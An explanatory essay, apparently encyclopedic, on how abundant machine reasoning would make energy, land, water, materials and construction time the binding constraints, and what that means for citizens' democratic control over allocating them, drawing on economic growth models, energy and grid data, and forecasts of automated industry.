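# Democratic control over physical resources when machine intelligence is abundant

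## What it means for intelligence to stop being the binding constraint

Democratic control over physical resources is the power of citizens to decide how a society uses its energy, land, water, minerals, machinery and sites. Elections, planning law, public utilities and taxes have long given citizens some of that power. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to supply nearly unlimited reasoning at low cost. What people can have would then depend mostly on physical things, which cannot serve two uses at once, unlike a proof or computer program that any number of people can use. For example, a hectare under a warehouse cannot also grow wheat.

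The terms "binding constraint" and "shadow price" come from linear programming, a branch of mathematics for getting the most out of limited inputs. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so that more of any other input adds nothing. An input's shadow price is how much more people could achieve with one extra unit of it. *Duality in Linear Programming*, a textbook chapter (McCarl and Spreen, 2020), contrasts prime farmland, which is limited and earns a rent, with air, which is effectively unlimited and has no market value. Nobody can live without air, but its shadow price is zero because there is always some left over.

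### A town with two inputs

A small town has 100 units of reasoning and 60 units of electricity. Each project, such as a clinic or a workshop, needs 2 units of reasoning and 1 of electricity. The town has enough reasoning for 50 projects and enough electricity for 60, so it completes 50 and has 10 units of electricity left over. Then reasoning becomes abundant, and the town has 1,000 units of it.

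| Reasoning | Electricity | Projects | Binding constraint | Shadow price of reasoning | Shadow price of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50 | reasoning | 0.5 projects | 0 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | electricity | 0 | 1 project |

Ten times as much reasoning yields a fifth more projects. Electricity becomes the binding constraint once reasoning reaches 120 units, so the other 880 go unused and adding more would produce no further projects. At exactly 120, the two inputs run out together. One more unit of either alone adds nothing, while losing one unit of electricity means one fewer project. McCarl and Spreen work through a similar case and conclude that shadow prices at such a point hold in one direction only. More generally, a shadow price holds only over a range. If the town with 1,000 units of reasoning could raise its electricity above 500 units, reasoning would become the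 binding constraint again.

In a competitive market, the change would also shift income from people who sell their thinking to people who own the power supply. The quantity of each input times its shadow price, summed over all inputs, equals the town's output, which is 100 × 0.5 = 50 projects before the change and 60 × 1 = 60 after it. McCarl and Spreen prove that this equality holds for linear programs in general. The whole value of output goes to reasoning before the change and to electricity after it.

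### Complements and substitutes

The town's projects use inputs in fixed proportions, but real production is more flexible. Two inputs are complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, as with trucks and drivers. They are substitutes if one can replace the other. How far abundant reasoning can raise output depends largely on whether reasoning and physical inputs are complements or substitutes.

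Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, put the matter in one formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, P the physical input, I the intelligence input, and τ the weight of the physical input. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. They are complements when ρ is below zero and substitutes when it is between zero and one. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, P stays at 1, and I rises from 1 to 100. If ρ is −1, output rises from 1 to 1.98 and can never exceed 2, however much intelligence is added. If ρ is one half, output rises to about 30 and has no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu call the first pattern intelligence saturation. In their account, much of the disagreement between economists who expect modest growth and AI experts who expect explosive growth is about the value of ρ.

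A related model splits production into many tasks instead of two inputs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat every task as an essential "weak link", so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, and in a talk on this model, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) estimated that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. In a more extreme calculation by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19 per cent. That figure is purely illustrative, and a different assumption about substitution would change it a great deal.

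The evidence for complements is mostly indirect. Kording and Marinescu borrow their value of ρ from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing, which is a reasonable stand-in but not a direct measurement. They also cite studies of chatbots at work, including Danish data in which users saved about 3 per cent of their time, but those chatbots were far weaker than the systems of late 2026. The historical record may be more persuasive. In an essay with the same title as the talk, Jones observes that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The comparison is weakened by the fact that those computers left most of the judgement to people. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth eventually explodes in a scenario where machines take over the last of the weak links.

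Better reasoning can also improve the production method. If the town's engineers find a design that needs 0.8 units of electricity per project instead of 1, the same 60 units complete 75 projects, so reasoning that looked worthless turns out to have value. Kording and Marinescu allow for this. In their account, perfect intelligence would have tools and machines working at their physical and institutional limits, and more intelligence yields nothing only beyond that point. The claim that further reasoning is worth nothing therefore applies to a given production method. The amount of waste that better designs could still remove varies from task to task.

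### Compute as a physical resource

Machine reasoning runs on compute, meaning chips and the electricity that powers them, so even abundant intelligence draws on the physical resources that everything else needs. The economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes attention and therefore makes attention scarce. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, extends Simon's point to AI and expects shortages of expertise and collaboration. The point applies more literally to chips and power, because machine reasoning physically uses them.

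Suppose machines do all of the town's reasoning, and each unit of reasoning uses 0.1 units of electricity. A project then takes 1.2 units of electricity, 1 directly and 0.2 for reasoning. With 60 units, the town can complete 50 projects, as many as when reasoning was scarce. If the machines become ten times more efficient, the town can complete almost 59.

Efficiency gains on that scale do happen. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months, whereas capital input in the United States grew by 2.9 per cent in 2024. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI systems that could run at near-frontier ability was growing about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 from efficiency and a factor of 2.5 from additional hardware. Only the hardware gain requires more chips, buildings and electricity every year.

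Economists do not agree on where compute belongs in their models. Kording and Marinescu count it as part of intelligence, along with the quality of the algorithms, which is why intelligence grows so fast in their simulations. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) instead groups computing hardware and robots with ordinary equipment and structures as physical capital, and treats all of it as a complement to the thinking that directs it. By this definition, a country with excellent software and few chips is short of physical capital. The second grouping suits questions of control better, because a government can tax a data centre, ration it or refuse it a site, but cannot do any of these things to an algorithm on its own.

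Even the most expansive of these models keeps output tied to physical resources. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which enough compute can do any kind of work. Machines take over all the tasks that growth depends on, and output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, even without further technical progress. But compute is finite at every moment, and for physical work Restrepo interprets compute as a bundle of computing and energy. Wages stay positive while labour's share of income falls towards zero, and most income goes to the owners of the bundle.

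### Allocation decisions and democratic control

A shadow price measures how much one more unit of a resource contributes to a goal, and somebody has to choose the goal. In the town example, every project counted equally. If the residents instead judge a clinic to be worth three workshops, and the town still lacks clinics, an extra unit of electricity is worth three workshops instead of one. With abundant machine reasoning, the residents could find the best plan for either goal in moments. They could also use it to inform their choice of goal, but that choice would still depend on what they value.

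An allocation decision settles how much of a resource to use, for what purpose, or for whom. In the town, the first question is whether to dam a second river for more electricity or leave the valley alone. The second is how to choose between clinics, workshops and a data centre. The third is which neighbourhood gets the clinic, and whether outsiders may buy the power. Different bodies can settle these questions separately. A national government might cap the water that a region draws and let a market divide it between farms and factories. A proposal may therefore give citizens a say over how much of a resource is used but not over what it is used for.

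Democratic control is the power of citizens to make, change or reverse an allocation decision, either directly or through bodies they can remove. A state power company is outside democratic control if voters cannot dismiss its directors, even indirectly. Private land can still be subject to democratic control if neighbours can vote to change its zoning rules. Regulation typically forbids some uses and lets the owner choose among the rest, and it is democratic control only to the extent that citizens can change the rules. Consultation gives citizens even less control, because officials can hear every objection to a data centre and still approve it.

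The useful test of democratic control is whether citizens can undo a decision they dislike. With physical resources, they have limited time to do so, because a vote against a dam achieves little once the valley has been flooded.

### How far the premise holds in December 2026

In mathematics, there is now strong evidence that machines can supply reasoning in bulk. AI systems have solved some of the field's most famous open problems, including ones that had defeated mathematicians for decades. No comparable change has reached construction or energy supply. *IEA: Global Electric Power Demand to Rise in 2026 and 2027* (Industrial Info Resources, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's forecast that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026 and 3.8 per cent in 2027, after growing by 3 per cent in 2025. Supply is growing at about the same pace, since grids must match it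 to demand almost moment by moment. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centres' consumption surged despite tightening bottlenecks.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicted roughly this unevenness in March 2025. It said AI would speed up fields that advance by pure reasoning or simulation more than those that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A proof needs little besides reasoning and compute, while a power station also needs steel, a site and years of work. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how soon anyone will build power stations faster.

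The rest of the premise is a hypothesis. Nobody has shown that machines will supply reasoning as readily in every field as they do in mathematics, or that robots will bring full automation, in which machines can do all the cognitive and physical work that production needs. Even if both happened, physical resources might not be the binding constraint everywhere. Conversable Economist names organisational and political change as another possible limit, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to the speed of human thought and the fixed schedules of institutions. These last limits would be a particular problem for democratic control, because public deliberation takes citizens' time, and abundant machine reasoning would not give them more of it.

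### Who should decide

Proposals differ mainly in who decides how scarce resources are used. Some would leave allocation to owners and markets, and tax or share the income from those resources so that everyone has money to bid with. Others would have elected bodies and citizens' assemblies plan that use directly. Advocates of local consent would let people who live near a project approve or refuse it through votes, permits and utility rules. Another proposal would give each person a budget of resources, which an AI agent could spend or trade for them. Under delegation, AI systems would allocate resources within limits that people set.

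How much the choice matters depends on which tasks still need physical inputs and how quickly the supply of those inputs can grow. All of these arrangements also require a state that remains accountable to its citizens, even after it no longer needs their labour.

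## Which tasks still need energy, land, materials and time

Abundant machine intelligence would speed up some tasks enormously and others hardly at all. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These copies would still have to wait for experiments and hardware, so Amodei expects each further gain in intelligence to add less.

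### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei offers a list of five limits, and calls it a guess:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Cleverer physicists would face the same shortage.
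- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

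Citizens choose some of the human constraints. Requiring a company to test a drug before selling it, or to consult residents before putting up pylons, causes delay, but it is also a form of democratic control. Amodei mostly has in mind rules that serve people badly. A government that removed every rule that causes delay would also undo some decisions that people want to keep.

Amodei expects most of these limits to be tight at first and then loosen as AI finds ways around them, with only physical law staying fixed. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or physicists might build a bigger accelerator sooner. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

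Some arithmetic shows why both halves of that guess are reasonable. Suppose a project needs five rounds of experiment, each with one month of thinking and eleven months in the laboratory. It takes 60 months, and instant thinking would cut that only to 55. If better reasoning also chose experiments well enough to need only two rounds, the project would take 22 months, because each round would still need eleven months in the laboratory.

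Amodei's main evidence that ingenuity has been scarce in biology comes from the history of discoveries such as CRISPR. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Such cases suggest that some discoveries were delayed for lack of an idea, though they don't show how many others still are. Amodei is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions matter more.

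The essay also drew an objection on the online forum LessWrong, where a reader commenting on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* saw no argument that AI would stop improving at about the level of the best humans. A reply quotes a footnote in which Amodei accepts that AI will probably build better AI but expects other factors to limit the effect. This is a good answer where the limit is a slow-growing cell, but a weaker one where a smarter system might find a method that needs no cells.

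### Seven tasks compared

Most projects mix steps that consist of reasoning with steps that do not.

| Task | What cheap reasoning shortens | What it leaves alone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | search, writing, formal checking | running the computers; readers' time to absorb the result | compute |
| Software product | design, coding, most testing | trials with users; customers' willingness to switch | people's time and habits |
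| Drug trial | choice of drug, trial design, analysis | recruiting patients; waiting for effects | patients and the speed of the body |
| Chip factory | chip design, plant layout, fault-finding | construction; specialised machines; power and water | machinery and building time |
| Power line | route planning, grid studies, paperwork | consent along the route; transformers; construction | consent and equipment |
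| House | design, permit application, scheduling | the plot; materials; building work | land and construction |
| City water supply | forecasting, leak detection, plant design | rainfall; pipes; energy for treatment | local water and infrastructure |

Mathematics and software come closest to needing only reasoning, because one computer can hold the problem, the attempted solutions and the test. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) gives the example of a table that mathematicians keep of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and can reach every other point in a limited number of steps. By 7 October 2026, that year's contributors had broken records 192 times, in 80 of the table's 126 entries. The burst coincided with new AI systems, although DeBardeleben notes that this does not prove the systems caused it.

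People can still limit how quickly the final stage of a task gets done. DeBardeleben observes that when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that October, the slow part became formal checking, independent review and correction. With software products, people become the limit earlier. A company might write a new payroll system in a day, but its customers still have to trust it with their records.

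A chip factory needs far more than a design. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, used in AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the agency's findings, reports that high-end memory has a lead time of one to two years and that manufacturers are wary of building too much new capacity. Some of the delay is therefore a business judgement, because a firm that doubts demand will last may choose not to build even when a design is finished.

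Reasoning can help most with power lines before construction starts. Many US grid operators are adopting AI software to speed up their connection studies, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research reported by the American Public Power Association in July 2026. A new power plant still needs permits, equipment, finance and agreements with landowners. US transmission lines can take a decade to build, according to Quartz (2026).

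A house needs a plot of land, however well it is designed. Robots might take over the building work, but the speed of construction would then depend on how fast industry could make robots. One physical shortage can also turn into another. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) recounts how a drought in 2023 drained the freshwater reserves of Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, and made its tap water unsafe to drink. Better forecasts might have given the city more warning, and better maintenance might have saved some water, but neither could have replaced the missing rain. Desalination could, but it would use a great deal of electricity.

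### Experiments as a scarce input

Science outside mathematics depends on observing and testing the physical world. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, assumes that machines do almost all scientific computer work better and more cheaply than people. Ideas, analyses and simulations would then pile up much faster than laboratories could test them. DeBardeleben calls the result a "scarcity inversion", in which the scarce things are the ability to choose worthwhile questions, access to experiments, confidence in what the evidence supports, and institutions that can answer for a decision. Telescopes have only so many hours of darkness, and a particle accelerator can serve only so many users.

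DeBardeleben raises the serious objection that choosing questions and checking results both involve reasoning, so capable machines should make them easier too. The reply is that inference cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, and that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

The objection and the reply can both be true. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and one in 50 leads to a discovery, so it makes two discoveries a year. If better reasoning raises the success rate to one in five, the same 100 experiments yield 20. Each discovery then takes five experiments instead of 50, consistent with the objection. But the number of experiments still limits the laboratory's output, and one more experiment would now add an average of 0.2 discoveries, up from 0.02. Better reasoning can therefore make the right to use a laboratory more valuable and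 the decision about who gets it more important.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that neither existing data nor simulations can fully replace experiments. Existing data can rule out many bad ideas, but observation alone establishes correlations, not causes. For example, patients who take a drug may differ from those who do not in ways that nobody recorded. A simulation is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, so simulations work best in fields where researchers have already done many experiments.

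Drug trials show that better reasoning can reduce the need for testing. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need huge studies to detect such a small benefit. In a standard two-group comparison, the number of patients required falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible.

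*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that personalised medicine could leave fewer eligible patients for each trial, because AI could design treatments for ever narrower groups. But if those treatments also work much better, each trial will need fewer patients. It is unclear which effect would be larger. A drug against ageing would also be hard to test because its full benefit might take decades to appear.

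Some of the shortage of evidence comes from how researchers report their results. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes researchers who leave out results that do not fit the expected conclusion, or who publish them long after the experiment. Other scientists may then repeat work without knowing it. Sharing results promptly would ease this part of the shortage without new laboratory equipment.

Working scientists seem to recognise the physical limits. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with scientists about their practical work. Many of the difficulties they described had less to do with reasoning than with keeping complicated physical conditions stable. They wanted AI to monitor experiments and catch human lapses, and did not picture it as a partner in reasoning. This is modest evidence, since people can misjudge what a better reasoner would do for them, and the interviews predate the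 mathematical results of autumn 2026.

### The physical requirements of compute

Machine reasoning is itself limited by physical resources such as electricity. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, equal to a constant draw of about 55 gigawatts. Consumption grew by 17 per cent that year across all data centres, and by 50 per cent in those that focus on AI. According to UNRIC, the United Nations University estimates the 2025 total at 448 TWh. The IEA and the university both expect data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

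AI's energy consumption is growing even though the energy used per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Making videos, or letting an AI agent work through a long assignment, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than generating simple text. A task that uses a thousand times more energy cancels three years of tenfold gains. Some of the growth is probably rebound, meaning that people use more of something when it becomes cheaper, and some comes from systems that can do things no earlier system could.

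Estimates of water use depend heavily on what they count. US data centres withdrew about 35 billion gallons (130 billion litres) in 2023, or 0.3 per cent of the public supply, according to *Ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, an article on the AI website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The centres consumed about half of this water and returned the rest, mostly as wastewater. According to the article, these figures assume well-run cooling and may be too low.

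The United Nations University also counts the water used in power generation, and projects that the worldwide water footprint of data centres will reach 9.3 trillion litres in 2030. Reuters' *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* (2026) describes this as about twice the 2025 level. The projection is equivalent to almost 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. Amazon's cloud business reported 0.02 litres per kilowatt-hour in Stockholm and 2.85 in Jakarta for 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*. Much of the larger footprint therefore probably arises at power stations. Because water use varies so much between sites, a global total is a poor guide to the strain on any one town.

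Saving one resource can use up another. UNRIC reports that replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70 per cent on average, but increases its water footprint more than thirtyfold and its land footprint a hundredfold. Engineers can calculate these amounts, but not how much farmland it is worth using to avoid a tonne of carbon emissions.

For many developers, a grid connection is the scarcest resource. *Curate* (2026), a report by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, shows that the queue of large electricity users with connection offers in Great Britain grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Data centres made up about 73 GW of the queue, while the whole country's peak demand was 45 GW.

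Those 73 GW exceed the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025, so most of the queue cannot realistically be built. Ofgem explains that a place in the queue costs little and makes land more valuable, which encourages developers to apply for several sites and even for projects they do not mean to finish. Similarly, of the generating and storage capacity that developers applied to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2020, only 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, and 75 per cent had been withdrawn.

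Even serious projects wait years for a grid connection. New Energy World reports that a study for the Greater London Authority found average waits of 7 to 13 years for data centres in London and 3 to 7 years in competing European cities. MEED's *AI is creating a grid capacity problem* gives waits of up to 7 to 10 years for Europe's main hubs, so the European figures are only approximate. In the United States, a typical power plant that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and plants took more than five years to start operating.

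American queues for connecting power projects to the grid have lengthened while computing has become far cheaper. The median time a project spends in a queue rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association. Better software evidently did not prevent the delay, although today's AI systems can do much more of the planning work than earlier programs could.

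Some American data centre developers are trying to avoid the wait by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that they must install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need, because data centres require reliable power and their demand swings sharply. They also have to buy gas turbines, which *The IEA Weighs in* says take about five years to arrive, compared with two to three years for transformers.

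### How much machine thought the energy supply could support

A much longer view makes energy look less restrictive. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, adapts a ranking of civilisations by energy use that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Sharma's formula multiplies three quantities:

C = f × P × η

Here P is a civilisation's total power, f is the share it uses for machine thought, η is the number of operations its computers perform per joule, and C is the resulting number of operations per second. Dividing C by the same figure estimated for one human brain gives a total in "brain-equivalents", which Sharma offers as a rough measure, not a count of minds.

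Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Sharma assumes that computers perform 10¹² operations per joule and that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. On those assumptions, devoting all the world's energy to computing would support 2 billion brain-equivalents, and devoting one per cent would support 20 million, or about one for every 400 people alive. Data centres used about 0.24 per cent of the world's energy in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that.

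The estimate of 20 million brain-equivalents is very uncertain. Estimates of the brain's processing rate alone differ a hundredfold, because researchers disagree about which events in a neuron count as operations. Nobody knows precisely how much of the world's computing serves AI, either. Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at a factor of 30 to 100 in either direction. At the wide end of that range, the true number could be as low as 200,000 (one for every 40,000 people) or as high as 2 billion (one for every four).

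How much machine intelligence people can have depends as much on hardware efficiency as on energy supply. Giving each of 10 billion people one brain-equivalent would take five times the world's present energy supply with Sharma's 2026 hardware. A tenfold improvement in efficiency would cut this to half the present supply, and a hundredfold improvement to 5 per cent. Physical law allows much larger improvements, since the minimum energy for erasing a bit is far below what chips use today.

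Sharma concludes that physical capacity is not the binding constraint on machine thought, and that who gets access to it matters more. This is plausible in the long run, but the formula omits chips, buildings, power lines and the years it takes to build them, and P includes fuel energy that power stations lose as heat. A country that voted to raise f to 5 per cent would still have to wait for transformers. It would also have to take the energy from heating, transport, farms and factories, or produce more of it.

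### Goods that more production cannot supply

With enough time, industry can make more of most things. Pueyo's *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems* traces food, housing and water back to four scarce inputs (land, raw materials, energy and human work) and argues that intelligence can make all four abundant. In 1800 a person had to work five hours to buy an hour of lighting, and now it takes less than a second of work. Nearly free energy could light vertical farms, and Pueyo also speculates that it could one day turn common elements into rare ones or make other planets habitable. The history of lighting is better evidence that such inputs can become abundant than that they can do so quickly, because the price took two centuries to fall and many power stations had to be built.

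Pueyo's account fits bread, electricity and ordinary houses well, but it does not fit a particular beach. Engineers could build a beach elsewhere, but a family that wants the bay where the grandparents lived would not accept it as a replacement. Producing more beaches would not increase the number of places on that bay.

A central location is harder to classify. Much of its value comes from being close to other people and the services they provide. Taller buildings and faster trains can relieve part of the shortage by bringing more people within reach of the centre, but there isn't room for everyone at the centre itself. Laws, such as limits on building height, also create some of the scarcity. A city's citizens could have more central homes by changing these limits, but they would lose a skyline or a quiet street that some of them value.

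The supply of human attention is also fixed, because everyone's day has 24 hours. How much this matters depends on what people want the attention for. Someone who wants a correct diagnosis may be happy with a machine, so that supply can grow with compute, but a machine cannot provide an evening with an old friend, however good its conversation is. Pueyo counts closeness to other people as scarce and notes that people buy it indirectly by paying to live near them.

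Growth can even increase competition for such goods. Suppose 1,000 families want one of the 100 houses that overlook a bay. If every family becomes ten times richer, 900 will still go without, and the families' higher bids will probably raise prices, which benefits the owners. An auction, a queue and a lottery would each pick a different 100 families. The town could instead keep the shore public, which would give all 1,000 families some time on the beach but no private view of it.

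## How fast physical supply could grow

Shortages of power stations, machines and houses matter less if industry can quickly build more. The speed of growth is often measured by doubling time, which is how long an economy or stock of machines takes to double. The economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) cites three scenarios from Anthropic in which the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year. Those rates imply doubling times of about 29, 13 and 5 years.

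Other forecasts differ even more. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that even superintelligent machines would bring explosive growth. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates that fully automated industry could double its output about once a year.

### Fukuyama's case against explosive growth

Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2026), accepts for the sake of argument that machines will become more intelligent than people. He still expects growth to disappoint enthusiasts, because intelligence is not what limits growth today. He argues that people together already have more cognitive ability than ever before, and that growth depends on building real objects.

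Fukuyama writes that at 10 per cent annual growth, China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and almost everything else. Product development is another obstacle, since designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again. He thinks no amount of intelligence could replace those trials with simulation. Software firms largely avoid this problem, and he believes their rapid growth has misled people about how other industries expand.

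Fukuyama's best example is about politics. An engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama objects that people already know what a good city water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, business owners do not want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. AI might understand these obstacles and still have no way to remove them.

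Cheap machinery would weaken some of these objections. If robots could lay pipes for a tenth of the present cost, residents would face smaller bills and the minister would need to find less money, but the gangs would have just as much reason to protect their trade.

Fukuyama is less convincing on manufacturing. He pictures a machine that designs a better mousetrap but cannot make one, and does not consider what would happen if machines also ran the factory.

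### Slow adoption

Even when a machine can do a job, organisations may take years to let it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They class AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies despite their enormous effects. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out the steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades.

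Narayanan argues in slides prepared for the World Bank that electricity transformed factories only after their owners had reorganised the work, and that self-driving cars took decades because developers had to learn from using them on real roads. He also reports that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. But hours of use are a poor guide to AI agents that work unattended.

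In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the argument as correct unless there is a future discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to build much better AI systems. The pair's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems. Slow adoption would give citizens more opportunities to shape how people use AI.

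The best measurements of this kind of delay come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone, and together they raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180 per cent. Projects rose by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent.

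People still had to review the code and manage its release, which limited the gain. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so the two are strong complements. In the formula Kording and Marinescu use for physical and intelligence inputs, this elasticity corresponds to a ρ of −3. With equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, even unlimited AI output would raise the total by only 26 per cent.

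The study also covered four app marketplaces. New apps became more common overall, but total use of them in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. Many of the apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

These results are good evidence about partial automation in one industry but weaker evidence about a factory with no human steps, because machines that could also review and release code would remove the limit Demirer and colleagues observed.

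### Binder's calculation

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy where production needs no people at any step. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker and ran around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

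Today, building many more factories would achieve little because nobody would be available to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, growth would depend on how quickly machines, buildings and power stations could produce more of themselves.

Binder estimates that speed with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy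 of 1950 was still much like the one Leontief had measured, while Binder applies the tables to a very different economy.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's technical series, uses an equation of this form:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Per dollar of output, A gives the goods that an industry uses up, D the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it must have. All remaining output goes into new capacity, so people consume nothing. Only one mix of industries lets every industry grow at the same rate, g, and that rate is the maximum the economy can sustain.

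With a single industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − a − d)/b. Suppose the industry needs 70 cents of equipment for each dollar of annual output, and that out of each dollar it uses up 40 cents of goods and spends 10 cents replacing worn-out equipment. If it invests the remaining 50 cents in new equipment, its capacity grows at a rate of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 a year, and doubles in just under a year.

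Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year with no new technology beyond the automation itself. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, but that automating research alone might not.

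In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 per cent of US output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. The calculation measures how much industry could make, and most of the output would be equipment for making more equipment.

### An illustrative example of self-reproducing machines

Suppose a community has 100 machines that never wear out. Each year, each machine can make either another machine or housing and food of equal value. These numbers are illustrative.

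| End of year | All output reinvested | Half of output reinvested | All reinvested, with an extra year to install each machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 225 | 200 |
| 3 | 800 | 338 | 300 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 506 | 500 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 759 | 800 |

With full reinvestment, the stock doubles every year. With half, it grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles in about 20 months. The installation delay eventually lengthens the doubling time under full reinvestment to about 17 months, because many machines are always waiting to start work.

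How much to reinvest is an allocation decision. If residents take half of the output from the start, they receive the equivalent of 50 machines in the first year and 169 in the fourth. If they take nothing for three years and then half, they receive the equivalent of 400 machines in the fourth year, and by the end of the fifth year they have received more in total than under the first plan. Some residents might not live that long, and others might doubt that the people in charge of the machines would ever start sharing. A vote could settle the question, but only if residents could still enforce the result after three years without a share.

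### Construction delays, consumption and clean energy

Binder also calculates what happens under less favourable assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested | roughly 1 year |
| Construction delays included | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |

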